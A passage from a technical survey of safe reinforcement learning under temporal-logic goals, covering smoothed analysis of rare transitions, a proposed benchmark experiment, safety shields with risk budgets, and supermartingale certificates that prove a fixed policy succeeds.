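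Structured perturbation changes only the probabilities that are already positive, which Christ and Yannakakis consider more natural. Suppose that noise adds a random amount between 0 and 0.01 to the exit probability p in the mirrored environments. If the adversary chose p = 10⁻⁶, the average wait for an exit falls from a million steps to about 920. For p = 10⁻⁹, it falls from a billion to about 1,600. Averaged over the noise, an agent that guesses if it sees no exit in N samples is wrong with probability at most

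1 / (2 · 0.01 · (N + 1)),

so 499 samples bring the risk down to 0.1 for every p. This kind of noise removes the counterexample.

Other environments remain hard with noise, such as the ten-state chain that takes more than a billion steps to cross although none of its transitions is rare. If noise raised every probability of moving forward from 0.1 to 0.11, the agent would still need about 480 million steps on average before it could learn anything about a choice at the end.

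The type of noise also matters. If noise changes each probability by up to 10% of its value, a one-in-a-million exit stays about one in a million. This may be the better model for accidents. Brake failures are rare in a well-built vehicle because engineers worked to make them rare, so there is no reason to expect noise to make them common.

Existing smoothed results concern computing time, not how much experience an agent needs. Christ and Yannakakis show that policy iteration, a standard way to compute the best policy when all probabilities are known, can remain slow despite the noise. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) prove that variants of policy iteration are fast for deterministic games with noisy rewards, and note that the earlier result rules out an extension to games with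 random transitions.

### A test that could decide

Nobody seems to have measured transient time, rare-transition probabilities or the effective horizon on the LTL benchmarks where deep reinforcement learning succeeds. Perez and colleagues calculated a recurrence time, but only for a product with 12 states. Without such measurements, we cannot tell whether these benchmarks are easy for the reasons the theory suggests.

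Experimenters could first translate some benchmark tasks into gridworlds small enough to list every state, combine them with the automaton, and calculate the quantities exactly. For the continuous versions, they could save policies at different stages of training, run each for a long time, and record how long the run takes to settle down and how often decisive events occur, such as falling into a trap. These estimates would be one-sided. The transient time B is a maximum over all policies, so a sample of policies can only give a lower bound, and the rarest event may not occur at all.

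The second step would be to change one quantity at a time. Wagner and colleagues' example suggests how. The robot chooses between a gamble, which leads with equal probability to a safe patrol or a dead end, and a room with a target behind a gate. The gate either opens with probability p at each attempt or never opens. The robot has settled down as soon as it enters the room, so the experimenters can reduce p without changing B. To change B instead, they can make the robot enter the room through an airlock that holds it for a random time, whatever it does. The number of states and the formula stay the same throughout.

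For an accuracy of ε = 0.1, Wagner and colleagues' bound of 1/p + B/ε² samples per state-action pair gives these predictions, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| p | B | Predicted samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1,300 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 10,300 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 30,100 |

The bound assumes that the agent can sample any state and action directly, so the ratios between rows matter more than the absolute numbers. The experimenters would fix the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, train it with many random seeds, and record the number of steps before 90% of the policies choose correctly. They know whether the gate ever opens, so they can judge each choice without watching an infinite run. Training runs would have to be much longer than 1/p steps, or the cut-off would change which choice is best.

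If the training time grows roughly as predicted, and the original benchmarks have a small B and no important rare transitions, favourable structure explains much of the success. If agents learn quickly on benchmarks where B is large or decisive events are rare, that explanation is wrong. If tasks with the same p and B need very different amounts of training, the experimenters could vary how easily random exploration finds a reward, for example by adding subgoals or lengthening a lock, and check whether the effective horizon predicts the difference.

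## How can a learned policy be kept safe or proved safe?

A company that wants to use a particular robot needs to know that it won't run into people in the company's building, not that the learning algorithm works in every environment. The two main tools for this are shields, which override dangerous actions while the agent runs, and certificates, which are mathematical proofs about a finished policy.

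### Why one policy can be easier to check

Checking a single policy is less demanding than giving a PAC guarantee. The check covers one environment and only has to show that the success probability is above some threshold, such as 99%. A verifier is also allowed to return "unknown", while a learner with a PAC guarantee has to return a good policy.

Despite these differences, a verifier that relies only on samples can miss a rare transition just as a learner can, as Akshay and colleagues showed. The check becomes possible because someone gives the verifier a description of the environment. If the description specifies that in the waiting state a₁ leads to the goal and a₂ to the trap, the verifier can prove at once that "always take a₁" succeeds with probability 1, even if the exit probability p is one in a trillion.

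### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The agent learns to save energy within these limits. The shield takes five steps:

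1. Translate the safety formula into a safety automaton, which enters an error state as soon as a run violates the formula. For the tank, it also tracks how recently the valve changed.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction. It lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. With the valve open, for example, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second.
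3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows.
4. Find the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Start with all states outside the error state, remove every state where no action is certain to stay in the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. While the agent runs, allow only actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

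The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, enough for three seconds without inflow.

The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. If it replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

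The shield works without access to the policy's internals, so the size of the neural network doesn't matter. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its performance. In all the experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones.

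A shield of this kind enforces only safety. It would let a patrolling robot stand still forever, since the robot would never hit an obstacle. The agent still has to learn to visit A and B.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose every attempt to leave the corridor has a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping into a forbidden room. The shield described above would block every attempt. Probabilistic shields instead allow violations up to a chosen probability.

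A simple shield blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that these "δ-shields" don't limit the total risk, because the risks they allow at different steps can add up. They also prove that no shield can both guarantee probabilistic safety and allow every safe policy.

The proof amounts to an example in which a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the agent may die with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always kills the agent. In room 1, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in room 2, so it must either block an acceptable policy or allow an unacceptable one.

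Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the agent a risk budget, which becomes part of its state. The budget starts at the permitted risk p. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every possible next state, under two rules:

- The average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current budget.
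- No state may receive a budget below the smallest risk achievable from that state.

In the coin-toss example, the agent can split its budget of 0.5 into 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, which allows the fatal action only in room 1. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises, the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, however little it has learned, and the best safe policy remains available.

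The experiments covered six environments, with permitted risks from 0.1% to 5%. The largest, a version of Pacman, has more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the permitted risk throughout training and in tests. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly in two tasks where the shortest route led through lava. They also earned more reward than agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods for learning under constraints.

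Heck and colleagues begin with a shield that allows only the safest actions and then allow further choices one at a time. They add a choice only if even the worst policy that the shield would then permit stays within the limit. In one test, a drone has to make deliveries in a model with 1,859 states. Its policy ignores safety, and the permitted risk is 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
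|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0% | 100% |
| classical | 0% | 21% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| new shield, built while the agent runs | 16.0% | 54% |
| new shield, built from earlier runs | 20.0% | 66% |
| new shield without memory | 5.4% | 24% |

The δ-shield made no difference here. It also allowed every action in a power-management task with a permitted risk of 1%, where the violation probability was 47.9%.

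A shield built while the agent runs may change only between episodes. If it could change during an episode, it might allow the fatal action in room 1 on the assumption that room 2 is safe, but whenever the agent landed in room 2, allow the fatal action there on the assumption that room 1 is safe.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The budget method requires the probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety. If the environment is a program, a computer may be able to extract them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a set of gridworlds and reports that an adversary in them kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training. For a physical robot, someone has to estimate the probabilities.

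*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates an interval for each transition probability from samples. The budget rule then has to hold for the worst probabilities within these intervals. With a confidence that the user chooses, all the intervals contain the true values, and the risk limit then holds in the real environment too. As with the PAC algorithms for unknown environments, the user also has to supply the transition graph or p_min.

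The tests used from 10 to 20,000 samples of each state-action pair and a 95% confidence level. With few samples, shields built from simple estimates frequently broke the limit. Shields built from intervals stayed within it, but the agents earned less reward until the intervals had narrowed. With too few samples, some tasks had no valid shield. Each test ran for only 15 episodes and was repeated with three random seeds, so the proof supports a small risk limit much better than the experiment does. The method also requires trying every action in every state in a simulator, including the dangerous ones, before the protected training begins.

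A robot without such a simulator has to collect its data while it acts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the graph. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its probability estimates and computes a new shield, which allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

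A cautious shield may block an action just because the agent has rarely tried it, which prevents the agent from learning that the action is safe. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of steps and picks an action at random. The method can therefore reduce violations during training but not rule them out.

In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, and the later rewards are riskier to reach. The table shows how the trained policies did:

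| Shield | Steps it looks ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| true probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| learned probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| learned probabilities | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| learned probabilities | 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| learned probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| learned probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With 100 steps of lookahead, the agent received less than half as much reward when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields with at most 75 steps of lookahead let it take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of the episodes were unsafe, compared with none at 100 steps.

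The 95% setting doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode, because the shield ignores risks that the agent has already taken. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe.

Other methods replace the model with a neural network that predicts danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate whether a whole multi-step skill will finish safely. They report considerably safer training on navigation tasks, with no loss of task performance compared with a shield that judges single steps. *ProSh* (2025) offers a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of such a network, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. The safety network of Manganaris and colleagues also predicts danger, and a program extracts its safety conditions from the task's automaton. These methods don't need a complete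 model, but a network that learns from experience can't reliably predict a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Proving that a policy succeeds

A certificate covers a fixed policy over an unlimited time. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, study tasks where the agent has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. To prove that a policy does this with probability at least q, they look for a function V of the state that meets four conditions:

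- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − q) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, V falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step, wherever it is at most 1/(1 − q).

For q = 0.99, V must be at least 100 in unsafe states. A gambler who starts with 1 euro and plays only games that are fair or worse reaches 100 euros with probability at most 1/100. For the same reason, V reaches 100 with probability at most 0.01. V's steady fall forces every run in which V stays below 100 to reach the target, as with the ranking supermartingales that Akshay and colleagues studied.

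The risk budget works the same way, since its average never rises and it equals 1 in unsafe states.

For the robot on the line, which steers to 0 and gets a Gaussian push at every step, we can find V by hand. The robot has to reach the stretch between 0.5 and 1 without leaving the range from −1 to 1. Let V be 0 in the target, 1 elsewhere in the safe range, and 100 outside it. At each step, the robot lands in the target with probability 0.0227 and outside the safe range with probability 0.00006. The average next value is therefore about 0.984, which is less than 1, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 99%. The same argument works if we replace 100 with 359, which proves 99.7%, almost exactly the true probability. (The definition requires a continuous V, so the jumps would have to become steep slopes.)

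Lasting safety has no target, and V only has to avoid rising on average. This robot has no such certificate for any q above 0, because the noise eventually pushes the robot out of the safe range.

### Finding and checking V with a computer

For more complicated systems, Žikelić and colleagues use two neural networks, one for the policy and one for V. They first train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. A learner then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite set of states, and a verifier checks the conditions everywhere. If the check fails at some states, the verifier adds them to the training set, and the loop repeats.

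The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid. At each point, it requires V to fall on average by more than

τ · K, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

where τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The Lipschitz constants L_V, L_f and L_π limit how fast V, the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to another. Between grid points, V and its expected next value can together change by at most τK, so the average must also fall there.

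The closer q is to 1, the harder this becomes. If V has to rise from 1 to 100 over a distance of 1, L_V is at least 99. With L_f = L_π = 1, K is then at least 297, and even with τ = 0.001 the required fall is about 0.3 per step. A grid with a spacing of 0.001 between −1 and 1 has about 4 million points in two dimensions and 16 trillion in four.

One remedy is to penalise large Lipschitz constants in training, as Žikelić and colleagues and *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) do. Another, used in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), is to work with the logarithm of V, which rises only from 0 to 4.6 when V rises from 1 to 100.

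Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three small tasks, with a limit of three hours for each run. The table shows the highest success probability that they could prove, compared with a simpler method that first proves the agent reaches the target and considers safety only afterwards:

| Task | Simpler method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| linear system with two state dimensions | 83.4% | 93.3% |
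| inverted pendulum with noise | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| avoiding two obstacles | failed | 90.4% |

These are lower bounds, so the true probabilities may be higher. They hold for every starting state in the specified set and for runs of any length, unlike a test score of 90%.

They also tried to certify policies after only brief ordinary training. With the policy fixed, verification failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the policy, verification succeeded on two, with proven probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance. It still failed on the pendulum, so the method needs a reasonable starting policy. A failed check doesn't show that a policy is unsafe, because the learner may not have found a suitable V.

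### Certificates for patrolling and other endless tasks

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all ω-regular specifications. These are the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can express, and they include every LTL formula.

For the patrolling robot in the building with eight rooms, V could be the expected number of steps until it completes its next lap. V falls by 1 per step on average until the robot completes a lap, when V may rise by a limited amount. If the robot stopped completing laps, V would keep falling on average forever, which is impossible because V can't be negative. The robot therefore completes infinitely many laps with probability 1.

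Abate and colleagues call such functions Streett supermartingales, after a type of automaton. Their algorithm searches for a polynomial policy and a polynomial certificate, and it finds them whenever polynomials of the chosen form exist. They demonstrated a prototype on several example problems. The certificate can only prove that a formula holds with probability 1, so it doesn't help if even the best policy has a small chance of failing. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends the approach to probabilities below 1, again for polynomial systems.

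*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (2025) points out that some policies satisfy their formula with probability 1 but have no Streett supermartingale. One example is an agent that steps left or right with equal probability on an endless line. It returns to its starting point infinitely often with probability 1, but the average wait for a return is infinite, so no finite V can fall by a fixed amount at each step of the wait. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the rule that V must never be negative, and reports that this substantially raises the success rate of automatic searches.

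### What each method has to know

| Method | What the user supplies | What it guarantees | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues' shield | an abstraction that includes every possible outcome | no violations | same guarantee |
| risk budget | probabilities of the transitions relevant to safety | risk at most p | same guarantee |
| risk budget with intervals | the graph or p_min, and a simulator to sample from | risk at most p, with chosen confidence | same guarantee, after sampling |
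| Brorholt and colleagues' shield | the graph | no limit on the total risk | fewer violations |
| learned danger predictor | experience | depends on the predictor's accuracy | fewer violations |
| reach-avoid certificate | dynamics, their Lipschitz constant, distribution of the noise | success probability at least q | none |
| Streett supermartingale | a model with polynomial expectations | formula holds with probability 1 | none |

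The methods that limit risk in advance don't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they all receive information that the learner in those theorems lacks. Safe exploration, which means avoiding violations while learning, also depends on such information. If an agent starts beside a cliff and doesn't know which of two actions leads over the edge, no algorithm can rule out a fall on the first step. For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues consider some approximate model unavoidable.

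### When the model is wrong

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) provides no safety guarantee if the environment doesn't conform to the shield's assumptions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an outcome that the abstraction rules out counts as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. For example, if water leaked out of the tank faster than the abstraction permits, the shield could stop protecting the tank when protection mattered most. A designer could use the unexpected outcome as an alarm and switch the system off.

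Researchers have also begun to repair outdated models and proofs. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the shield's assumptions about the environment and explains which ones it weakened. *VeRecycle* (2025) tries to reuse reach-avoid certificates after the dynamics have changed.

A wrong probability in a model is harder to notice than an outcome the model treats as impossible. The proof for the robot on the line assumes that the push has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the robot succeeds with probability 98.2% instead of the certified 99%. About 200 observed pushes would be enough to detect this error. If the standard deviation is right but something knocks the robot out of its safe range once in a thousand steps, the success probability falls to 95.5%, and 200 observations have an 82%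 chance of missing the problem.
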